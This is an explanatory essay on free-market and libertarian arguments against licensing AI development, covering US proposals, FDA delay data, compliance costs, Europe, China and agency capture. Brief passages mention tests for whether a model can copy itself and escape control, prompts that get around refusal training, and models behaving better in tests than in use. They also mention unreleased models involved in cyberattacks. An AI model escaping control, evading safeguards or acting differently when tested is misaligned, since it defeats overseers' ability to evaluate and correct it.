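# The libertarian and innovation-policy case against licensing AI development

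## What AI licensing would require, and who opposes it

AI licensing would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing an artificial intelligence model. No US federal statute requires this. The idea reached Congress in May 2023, when the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, recommended it to a Senate subcommittee, and it has come up again in several forms since. Analysts at a few free-market think tanks have opposed it from the start. They argue that anyone should be free to build and offer an AI model, and that the law should address harm when a model causes it. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

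### Licences and registers

Under a licence to release, also called pre-approval, a company may train any model but may not offer it until an authority has cleared it. Drug regulation works this way. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for a strict version, in which the government requires a minimum set of experiments and bases its licensing decision partly or wholly on their results.

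A licence to train applies earlier, before the training run begins. Such rules are less common, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections. The reason to license AI training is that a model can do damage before its release. Thieves may steal it, or the company may use it internally and never sell it. A training licence could therefore require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new run.

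Registration is the mildest of these rules. The developer files information about a model, and the government gets no veto. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed it as a simple first step. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) worked out a version in which developers would report their models before public deployment. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) found broad agreement among such proposals on what to file (a model's size and architecture, its training process and data) and on banning the use of unregistered models. Registration is therefore a condition of release, but any developer can meet it by filing.

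A registration requirement can easily become a licensing requirement. Guha and colleagues give the example of medical devices. Every manufacturer must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and riskier devices also need approval. Several AI proposals combine registration and approval in the same way. Registration also needs enforcement to work. In one sample of clinical trials, almost 55% broke the federal rules on reporting results despite the threat of daily fines, and officials avoided punishing anyone.

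### The American proposals, 2023 to 2025

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, recommended that the government consider combining licensing and testing for the development and release of models above some threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for specifics, Altman asked for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control.

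Altman was less sure where the threshold should lie. He said the easiest measure would be the amount of computation that goes into a model, but he preferred a list of abilities, and offhand suggested manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. He intended the scheme for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for models with the abilities they had in 2023, and he wanted small companies, researchers and open-source projects to be exempt.

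Senator Lindsey Graham compared the plan to nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license a plant before anyone can build it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review like the FDA's. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the doubter on the panel, asked for rules on particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. The industry remained split that summer. Axios reported that Microsoft favoured licences for "highly capable" models, while Google and IBM preferred to rely on existing agencies.

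In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, issued a short framework for legislation. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit the companies.

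The framework covers more systems than Altman's plan, including GPT-4, which was already on the market, and facial recognition systems, which need not be frontier models. It is also less strict, because its conditions concern how a company runs itself and it names no test that a given model must pass. Hawley had told Axios in July that he pictured something closer to disclosure, because a licence that only the biggest corporations could obtain would defeat the purpose.

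Two years later the same senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would apply to any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that this was perhaps more than any model had yet used. Developers of such systems would have to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and open-source release would count as deployment. Fines would start at $1 million a day. Because the bill defines a developer to include anyone who starts a training run, even a company that never released anything would have to participate.

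It is debatable whether this amounts to licensing. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, described the bill as requiring "testing and approval" before deployment, which goes beyond the text. The bill sets no pass mark and gives the Secretary of Energy no express power to reject a model. But it never defines when a developer has finished participating, and it doesn't limit the number or timing of requests, so an official could delay a launch by repeatedly asking for material. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Ball does not oppose all regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends statutes that cover large AI developers as companies.

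Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), from a blog on security rules, reaches a conclusion similar to Ball's. It finds no formal power of oversight in the bill, but it sees a de facto regulatory scheme that is bound to grow into an active one. The bill gives some support to that forecast, since it orders the Secretary to send Congress, within 360 days, a plan that includes recommended licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026, and other members have since offered their own.

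### The case for licensing

Anderljung and colleagues base their case on features of frontier models that most other software lacks. One is that abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as arithmetic or answering questions in Persian, have sometimes improved suddenly. Researchers dispute how to interpret these jumps. Other abilities appear only after release. Users discovered that telling a model to reason step by step could make it much better at solving problems, and customers can extend a model by training it further on their own data or connecting it to other tools.

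Safeguards are also unreliable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the training. Developers cannot fully guard against capabilities they do not know a model has.

A model is also hard to take back once people have copied it. Training the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one was far cheaper, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Early that year, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about a week, users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. A regulator can order a carmaker to recall a car but has no comparable way to retrieve copied files.

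Punishing a developer afterwards would come too late for the worst of these cases, so Anderljung and colleagues look to industries where permission comes first, such as air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. But they think safety standards and reporting duties should come before licences, and that licensing is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. Requiring licences for the models of 2023 might have burdened developers out of proportion to the risk. They also warn that regulation can slow safety research and strengthen incumbents, and that an agency short of expertise is more prone to regulatory capture, in which it drifts towards serving the firms it regulates. Opponents of licensing could agree with most of these points. Some would add that the paper's contributors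 included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that could afford a licence.

The size of the danger remains in dispute. Guha and colleagues were sceptical about the models of 2023. In a much-publicised classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots had given students without scientific training advice on causing a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar advice by browsing Wikipedia. They were reminded of 2010, when Congress held hearings on synthetic biology amid fears of home-made plagues that never came. Anderljung and colleagues accept the standard behind this objection, since they too would call an ability dangerous only if it significantly raises the risk above what people could do without the model. But the answer can change with each generation of models, so legislators can learn little about the next one from a reassuring result for 2023.

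### The opponents

The central figure among opponents of licensing is Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute in Washington. According to the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he has spent 34 years arguing for technological freedom and previously worked at the Cato Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, among others. Mercatus is a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia that promotes what it calls "market-oriented ideas". *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017), which he co-wrote while at Mercatus, applied his general view of technology to AI six years before Altman's testimony.

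His frequent ally Neil Chilson, now at the Abundance Institute, is a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. Weeks after the Senate hearing, the two men published a reply through the Federalist Society, *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), which laid out most of the arguments that opponents still use. Jennifer Huddleston and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also oppose licensing.

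The circle is small, and its members write together across institutions. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), from R Street and the Abundance Institute, wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* to document what they regard as extreme rhetoric about AI. Thierer also has a tie to organised business through his service on a US Chamber of Commerce AI commission, which he disclosed in his testimony to a House subcommittee on "White House Overreach on AI".

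Opponents of licensing do not all object for the same reason. Libertarians object to the state having the power to refuse a license, however wisely officials might use it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, took this position in 2026 on a White House plan for AI legislation. In *Trump's AI plan clears the field*, it called the preemption of state AI laws urgent but also demanded firm limits on federal power, since Washington usually preempts state laws with the intention of regulating in their place.

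An innovation-policy analyst compares the burden of a permission rule with the harm it would prevent. Thierer and Chilson's essay mostly takes this approach. They ask policymakers to weigh benefits and risks one application at a time and, where they find a gap, to look first to agencies that already know the industry. Thierer also draws on the libertarian tradition, defending free experiment both as a source of prosperity and as a liberty in its own right. Proof that a licence would impose little burden and prevent a catastrophe ought to persuade the analyst, but a libertarian could accept that proof and still object.

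### Permissionless innovation and its exceptions

The group is united by the principle of permissionless innovation. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, defined it as the view that experiments with new technologies and business models should generally be legal unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. He contrasted it with the precautionary principle, under which society holds a technology back until its developers show that it is safe. In practice, permissionless innovation puts the burden of proof on the regulator, while the precautionary principle puts it on the inventor.

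Thierer defends the permissive default on the grounds that people learn what works, and what is dangerous, by trying things, so a rule against trying them also prevents the learning. The loss is hard to see because nobody misses a product that never existed. His main example is the internet. Commercial use was illegal until 1989, and an MIT handbook of 1982 warned students that sending email for profit over the internet's forerunner, the ARPAnet, was "both anti-social and illegal". Online commerce, search engines and social networks followed once the government lifted the restriction. The example illustrates well what a ban can prevent, but it is less informative about technologies whose failures nobody can undo, because most early failures on the internet did little harm.

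In 2022 Thierer applied the argument to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, an essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog. He wrote that precautionary rules will regulate problems that never develop and miss harms that nobody foresaw, since only experience reveals some harms. Anderljung and colleagues also observe that testing before release cannot find everything, but they draw a different conclusion because they doubt there will always be time to correct mistakes.

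In the 2022 essay, Thierer does accept the strictest controls when potential harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thought that autonomous weapons already met this test and that some police profiling algorithms might, and he accepted limits on nuclear and chemical technologies even outside the military. In the later R Street interview, he says the harm must be highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible "and catastrophic". The change from "or" to "and" may be only a habit of speech, but it greatly affects which risks could justify a licence. A small chance of an AI-assisted pandemic could be enough if a harm needs only one of these qualities, but if it needs them all, almost nothing qualifies until it is imminent.

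In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), Thierer conceded that neither permissionless innovation nor the precautionary principle is as rigid as its critics make out. Graham held up nuclear power as the model for licensing AI. Thierer agrees that nuclear technology needs some limits, but he calls it "the ultimate example" of an industry that precaution destroyed.

Thierer wants those who call for restrictions to establish the risk first, through an analysis that includes the benefits that would be lost. This demand is hard to meet for frontier models. Supporters of licensing answer that much of the evidence can come only from testing the models, and that without a legal duty a developer may decline to test or may withhold the results.

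## Delay, barriers to entry and competition with China

Opponents of licensing argue that delaying a model's release for testing can itself do harm. They returned to the argument in the spring of 2026, after Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration might hold back advanced models, like drugs, until they had been "proven safe". Chilson and Thierer (2026), in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, replied that drug approval has itself caused many deaths.

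### The cost of delay at the FDA

Chilson and Thierer argue that everyone knows whom to blame when officials approve a drug that later injures people, but nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a good drug that officials delayed. They call these patients the "invisible graveyard". Officials therefore have a reason to ask for one more study even when waiting causes more deaths than it prevents.

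William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, had described a related pressure decades earlier. In *Controls of Drug Utilization* (1978), he thought that officials naturally lean towards caution because they must approve a drug without knowing how doctors will use it. The pressure could be stronger on officials licensing a general-purpose AI model, which people can put to far more uses than any drug.

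Chilson and Thierer's main example is beta blockers, a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They write that experts estimate this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and that FDA delay in general causes tens of thousands of deaths per decade.

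Both figures match estimates in Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), an article in the Cato Institute's journal. His beta-blocker estimate, however, concerns a different drug and a different use. In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol for preventing second heart attacks, which the agency estimated could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. The study behind the decision had appeared seven months earlier, so Gieringer attributed 4,000 to 5,800 deaths to the review. He also counted from 1974, when the first clinical evidence for this use of beta blockers appeared, and got 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. The larger total assumes that officials should have acted on the early evidence. Doctors could also have prescribed propranolol for these patients, although Gieringer notes that they are usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses.

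Critics of the FDA also quote a rounder figure of ten thousand lives a year. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) attributes it to Wardell, who made the estimate in 1978 for practolol, a beta blocker that British doctors had prescribed earlier in the decade. Practolol had turned out to damage some patients' eyes, skin and abdominal lining, and Gieringer lists it among the drug disasters of the period, with about 1,000 claims. According to Econlib, an economics website, the FDA held back beta blockers mainly for a different reason, the fear that long-term use might cause tumours. Beta blockers as a class did save lives, but the delay also spared American patients from injury by practolol.

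To measure the effect of delay across all drugs, Gieringer first estimated how much of the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 came from new medicines. He calculated that postponing those benefits by one year would cause 32,000 to 76,000 deaths a decade. Reviews of important drugs took 8 to 19 months at the time, so he put the deaths from delay at 21,000 to 120,000 a decade. He compared this with the 5,000 to 10,000 casualties a decade that the FDA's extra caution might have prevented.

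Gieringer called his inputs "best guess" estimates and warned that the method could overstate the harm from delay, since some benefits of a drug do not depend on its approval date. He also left out non-fatal illness and the drugs that companies never developed. The economist Sam Peltzman had tried to measure the loss from those undeveloped drugs. After Congress began to require proof of effectiveness in 1962, the average number of new drugs fell from 40 a year to 16. Gieringer doubted that regulation explained the whole decline, because the decline began some months before the law took effect and happened in other countries too.

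There is fairly good evidence that the FDA was too slow in the 1960s and 1970s, though the death tolls are rough estimates. The implications for AI are less clear, because a patient waiting for a drug may have no other treatment, whereas a customer waiting for a new model still has the old one. Chilson and Thierer point out that one model can serve medicine, cybersecurity and scientific research at once, so holding it back could slow progress across the economy, but they do not estimate by how much.

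The incentive to delay also weakens when the people waiting can put pressure on the regulator. Congress held hearings on slow drug approvals in 1979, more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA in 1988, and in 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. An AI agency would face well-funded developers and their customers from the start, so it would hear about delays sooner than the FDA did.

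### How long a review would take

Chilson and Thierer contrast the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug takes to get from discovery to registration with AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". The drug figure, which they take from the US National Academies of Sciences, includes laboratory work and clinical trials, whereas the model figure is roughly the time a model spends on the market before a newer one replaces it.

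The FDA's own review is much shorter. FDA's *Priority Review* gives the agency's goal as acting on standard applications within 10 months and priority applications within six. For novel drugs, the FDA counts from a filing date 60 days after submission, so a standard review takes about a year from submission. *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports a median of 11.7 months for novel products approved in 2024. Some applications need another round of review. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives preliminary first-round approval rates of 76% for priority applications and 68% for standard ones.

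Approval rules cause more delay than the review alone, because the FDA also helps determine which trials a company must run. In 1996–98, an average of 5.9 years passed between a company's request to begin human trials and its application for approval, and the agency took another 1.4 years to decide. But companies would run many of these trials anyway. Even the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, an attack on the FDA's approval process, accepts that much clinical testing is necessary and would happen without regulation. The delay that regulation causes is therefore longer than the review but much shorter than 10 to 15 years.

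Even with this correction, drug-style review is unsuitable for AI. A review of 11.7 months would take up 78% to 117% of the 10 to 15 months a model stays current, so some models would be out of date before anyone could buy them.

A milder 90-day review would take about three of those 10 to 15 months, or 20% to 30% of the model's time on the market. A three-week review would take 5% to 7%. These figures assume that the model's last day on the market stays fixed, as it would if a competitor outside the scheme released something better. If every competitor faces the same 90-day wait, each replacement also arrives 90 days later, so every model keeps its full time on sale but customers get each improvement three months late. A developer could shorten the wait by letting officials test the model while its own staff are still testing it.

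How long reviews last depends partly on funding and the wording of the statute. Pharmacy Times (2025) reports that FDA decisions took an average of 21 to 29 months before Congress introduced fees in 1992 and take about 10 now. Congress could also set a deadline, as American drug law did until 1962. Opponents have reason to doubt that a deadline would hold, because an agency can pause it by asking for more information. They also fear that AI reviews would come to take as long as other federal safety reviews. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, cites the five to nine years that the Federal Aviation Administration takes to approve new aircraft. Frequent updates would add to the delay if each one needed fresh approval.

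### Fixed costs and small firms

Huddleston, the Cato analyst, argued in Reason's *Harsh AI Regulation From Congress Imperils Innovation* (2023) that a large company can survive a delay that would ruin a small one. She wrote that licensing favours companies that can spend large sums on dealing with the bureaucracy, and would create a "moat" around the existing leaders. Some start-ups, she added, might sell to a bigger company to escape the cost. She found it ironic that sponsors of the Senate licensing plan were among the most vocal critics of concentration in the technology industry.

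The argument depends on compliance being largely a fixed cost. A developer needs lawyers, security audits and a set of safety tests whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose a licence costs $5 million. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of that revenue on the licence, and a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. If the start-up also pays $2 million a month for staff and computing, a 90-day wait costs it a further $6 million before the new model earns anything. The large company has the same wait but can cover its expenses with sales of its older models.

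Supporters of licensing reply that a threshold can exempt small developers. Altman wanted such an exemption, and the 10^26 threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the same effect. A company that can afford that much computing is not a small business in the ordinary sense. If its training run costs $100 million, a $5 million licence adds 5% to the cost, and the price of computing is a far greater barrier to competitors than the licence.

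Opponents answer that a licensing rule can hurt small firms even if it exempts them. Many start-ups and university labs build on open models that a larger developer has trained and released. If that developer cannot get a licence, the start-ups and labs lose the model. Open releases might also be the hardest for an agency to approve, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. And a developer that gives its model away may have no sales revenue to pay for the application.

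A fixed limit on computation also covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years. Congress could raise the limit to keep pace, but better training methods also let smaller runs produce more capable models, which would give regulators a reason to lower it. Days after Altman's testimony, the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity predicted in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* that a promising start-up would choose to stay below the limit to avoid the costs that come with growth.

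A high threshold answers most of Huddleston's objection as long as only a few very rich companies train frontier models. It does much less for people who depend on open models.

### The evidence from Europe

Opponents of licensing often cite Europe as proof that regulation harms a technology industry. In his May 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer said that Europe had "decimated" its digital sector by over-regulating it.

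*Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, a Cato Institute paper (Levine, 2025), reports that the seven largest American technology firms are together worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU. Of the world's 50 largest technology firms, 36 are American and three are European. Start-ups in the United States raised 165% more venture capital in 2023 than those in the EU. Levine calls Europe's habit of regulating before harm occurs a "key culprit" in the gap.

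The numbers show a gap but not its cause, and Levine does not try to separate the effect of regulation from other differences between the two economies. He also considers state and local AI laws of every kind, not just licensing. He defines their opportunity cost as the expense of administering them plus the output the economy loses, including, in the long run, products that never appear. He cites forecasts that AI could raise global output by 2% to 10% within a few years but does not estimate how much of that gain any particular rule would prevent.

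Better evidence comes from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding for European and American technology start-ups before and after that date. Relative to American deals, European deals fell by about 18% in number and about 40% in average size. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the market, it estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

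These studies support the claim that compliance costs deter new firms. They are weaker evidence about licensing, because the GDPR regulates how firms handle personal data and punishes violations with fines, but requires no permission to launch an ordinary app. It also applies to almost any business with European users, including single programmers, whereas a frontier licence might apply to only a handful of companies. A licence could therefore burden each developer more heavily but affect far fewer of them. Neither study estimates the value of the privacy that users gained.

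*The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), by the Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford, disputes the broader claim that regulation caused Europe's lag. Bradford attributes the lag mainly to a market still divided by national laws and languages, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and less success in attracting skilled immigrants. The timing partly supports her, since Amazon, Google and Facebook were dominant well before the GDPR took effect in 2018. Thierer could reply that Europe had strict privacy rules long before then. Bradford's account is compatible with the two GDPR studies, because a law can noticeably reduce investment and still explain only a small part of a gap as large as Levine describes.

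### Approval as a source of trust

Regulation can also increase demand. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA turned a trade full of quacks into a market that people trust. Because companies could not sell a drug without evidence, they had to find out whether their drugs worked. A hospital choosing between AI diagnostic tools today faces a problem similar to an early drug buyer's, since every seller promises accuracy and the hospital can't easily check. Gieringer, though a critic of the FDA, conceded that delay might increase confidence in a new drug and so help it spread faster after approval.

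*Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* offers off-label prescribing as a counterexample. Doctors often prescribe drugs for uses that the FDA has not approved, relying on journals, colleagues and reference books. One study found that a standard reference work recognised such uses an average of 2.5 years before the agency did. So trust can develop without an official decision on each use. But these drugs had already passed the FDA's safety tests for another purpose, so the example is weak evidence about a market with no approval at all.

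Consumer demand for AI did not depend on approval, since ChatGPT found a mass audience without it. The trust argument is more persuasive for hospitals and other buyers for whom a mistake has serious consequences. AI Now thinks the FDA's methods suit particular applications better than the general-purpose models behind them, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general model might do. It also concedes that FDA approval has hindered competition between drug companies.

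### Competition with China

A 90-day review hurts an American developer most when a rival does not have to wait, and opponents of licensing expect China to be that rival. Castro argues that other countries will keep producing frontier models whatever the US government does, and that anyone will be able to download the open ones. American firms would then bear the cost of compliance while determined criminals got similar abilities elsewhere. Thierer told the House subcommittee that heavy regulation would make it harder to stay ahead of China, and Americans for Prosperity had said the same of licensing in 2023.

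But China has its own approval system, which Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026). In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added a security assessment for generative AI services open to the public. Officials had presented these as light requirements, but by Loesel's account they turned registration into licensing by withholding it until a model satisfied them on safety and on loyalty to "core socialist values".

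Loesel tells this history to warn Americans that a modest review can grow into political control. The history also complicates the claim that rivals will not wait, because a Chinese company needs its government's consent before offering a chatbot to the public in China. Chinese developers have nevertheless advanced quickly. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months.

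China's record is evidence that a country can require approval for public AI services and stay close to the frontier. But Chinese developers might have caught up already without this requirement, and American limits on the export of advanced chips also affect the gap. The two countries would also be checking for different things, and checking a chatbot for forbidden political opinions may be quicker than finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

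The Chinese assessment applies to public services, so a company can train its next model while officials examine the current one. An American rule that applied only to release would allow the same. Suppose American models are six months ahead and each must wait 90 days for approval. Their lead in the market would fall to about three months, but the laboratories would still be six months ahead in what they could build, and their staff could use the finished model while they waited. Each release would come 90 days late, but the delays would not add up unless the developer had to wait for one approval before starting work on another model, or lost so much revenue that it could not pay for the next training run. Requiring a licence to train carries more risk, because it can delay the research itself.

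Even with a short delay, American developers could lose customers abroad. A foreign company that adopts a Chinese open model during those 90 days may build its products around it and see little reason to switch when the American model is released.

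## Agency power, free speech and international enforcement

Opponents of licensing object to the delay and also to the veto over new models that even a quick review would give officials. In their 2023 essay *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, Thierer and Chilson argue that no single agency could know enough to use that veto well, and that the largest AI companies would soon influence its decisions.

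### Expertise and capture

They write that Congress has good reason to create an agency when a problem calls for specialised knowledge. If the knowledge is easy to get, Congress can write the rules itself. If several problems call for different kinds of knowledge, different agencies should handle them. A single AI agency fails this test, in their view, because people use AI in every industry. Its risks in policing have little in common with its risks in music or gaming, and dozens of agencies already have expertise in particular fields. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, can order unsafe products off the market whether or not they contain AI. An agency with authority over all uses of AI would have to regulate the whole economy and become a "shadow legislator" in place of Congress.

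This argument works well against a single regulator for every use of AI. It is less effective against an agency that licenses only frontier models, which would need to know how to test a model for hacking ability but not how police departments should use it. Thierer and Chilson concede that AI has a "common core of technical knowledge" and that gathering it in one place may have some advantage. Guha and colleagues doubt that agencies can hire and keep enough technical staff, which is a reason to pool the few they have. But they also advise against an AI super-agency, since it might duplicate the work of regulators that already know a field. The FDA, for example, had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022, the first of them in 1995.

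Some of the relevant knowledge is secret. *Check Before Launch*, the think tank Third Way's case for mandatory vetting, would have evaluators consult the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security. The vetting could go through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with their developers, or through independent private auditors. In a May 2026 newsletter that the advocacy group Encode reposted, Chilson supported CAISI's voluntary tests because companies do not always know what the government knows about foreign adversaries. He objects, however, to giving officials a veto.

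Thierer and Chilson think regulatory capture is most likely in agencies that write rules for one industry, because the agency and the established companies both dislike disruption. Companies that help write the first rules can also raise their rivals' costs, adding to the fixed compliance costs that already burden small firms. They describe Altman as "chummy" with senators at the May 2023 hearing, where Senator Dick Durbin was delighted that AI companies were in effect telling Congress, "Stop me before I innovate again!"

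The worries about expertise and capture are in some tension. An agency that regulated the whole economy would deal with too many industries for any one of them to control it easily. A frontier-model agency would deal with only a handful of companies, so it would be easier to capture, but its need for specialised expertise would also be easier to justify. Thierer and Chilson's own account implies that many of the regulators they prefer, such as those for cars and drugs, also run a high risk of capture, because each oversees a particular industry.

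From 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he writes that broadcast licences were originally meant to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but that industry pressure eroded these expectations until the licences mainly protected the businesses that held them. He therefore rejects licensing for AI, but he still wants a new federal agency with expert staff and the power to enforce standards on every AI provider. One of his models is the FCC's standard for devices that emit radio signals, which covered even the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo. The standard limits the effects a device may have on other users of the spectrum and leaves the design to the manufacturer.

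Wheeler's experience is good evidence that licences can serve the licensees, but part of it applies only to radio. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, so each licence shuts out other applicants, whereas an AI agency could license every developer that passed its tests. The danger would be that incumbents might shape the tests to suit their own methods. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring the agency to publish draft tests and by limiting officials' moves into the companies they regulate. Thierer and Chilson are content to rely on other agencies with the same weakness, but do not explain why such measures would fail for AI.

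### What a licence would certify

Carpenter and Ezell examine what makes drug approval workable and find that many of those conditions are missing for AI, though they take no position on whether the benefits of drug approval outweigh its drawbacks. A drug is a fixed molecule, and the regulator knows who makes it, can follow its trials and has decades of knowledge about what may go wrong, such as liver damage. An AI model can gain new abilities after its release as customers modify it, so the agency would have to decide which changes create a new model that needs a new licence. Changes also make it hard to combine evidence, because people using different versions of a model don't have comparable experiences in the way that thousands of patients with the same hip implant do.

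Developers often update their models to fix faults or keep up with changing conditions. Guha and colleagues describe a partial solution the FDA has begun to explore for medical devices, which lets a manufacturer get planned updates approved along with the original device. They doubt the FDA's methods would suit frontier models. A car-crash test can imitate common accidents because engineers know how people use cars, but a general-purpose model has no particular task for a test to imitate.

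Passing a test may also be weak evidence that a model is safe. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not assume a severe enough fall in house prices. Red teams likewise look mainly for dangers someone has already imagined. Training may also teach a model to behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

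In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) rejects certification altogether because of the same difficulty. He distinguishes risk, where people can estimate the odds of a known harm, from uncertainty, where they do not know what the harm might be. He thinks drugs present mostly risk and AI models present mostly uncertainty. Developers with full access to their own models still cannot stop them from inventing facts, so Lyons doubts that a government programme could certify a model as safe. He says it would offer at most "a false sense of security", a phrase Chilson also used in the newsletter.

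Lyons prefers to rely on companies' own incentives, and cites Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 after in-house tests showed that it could find and exploit security flaws across the digital economy. This counts against part of his argument, because testing before release found the danger. Officials or outside auditors with the same access might have found it too. A licence could also certify something narrower than safety, such as that a model gave no serious help with making biological weapons in a published set of tests. Such a licence would not cover unforeseen dangers, so someone would have to keep monitoring the model after release, as Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, pointed out in the newsletter.

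Carpenter and Ezell argue that the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing strict rules on testing and development and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk. The FDA struggles to enforce such rules even for drugs. Five years after the agency's 2008 drug approvals, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they owed. Banking supervision works partly because it has a large staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face no comparable oversight.

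These obstacles may not be permanent. The federal drug law of 1906 let officials inspect drugs and remove them from the market but gave them no veto over new ones. Federal law added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, partly because the science of testing had improved. AI regulation could likewise begin with duties to test and report, and add a veto only once the tests are reliable. A flaw in this gradual approach, according to Carpenter and Ezell, is that the worst AI accidents may leave no chance to learn from them.

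### Models that stay inside the company

Even reliable tests would miss some dangers if they applied only at release. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the newsletter that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use their models internally. Pre-approval would not address that use, and it would lengthen the time a company has an advanced model that independent experts cannot examine. Toner prefers to give agencies early access but no veto. She thinks CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, should have had Mythos early enough to help American infrastructure companies prepare their defences.

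The events of the following summer support her. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, describe badly designed experiments by AI companies that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models involved had not been released to the public, so a release licence would have come too late to prevent the attacks.

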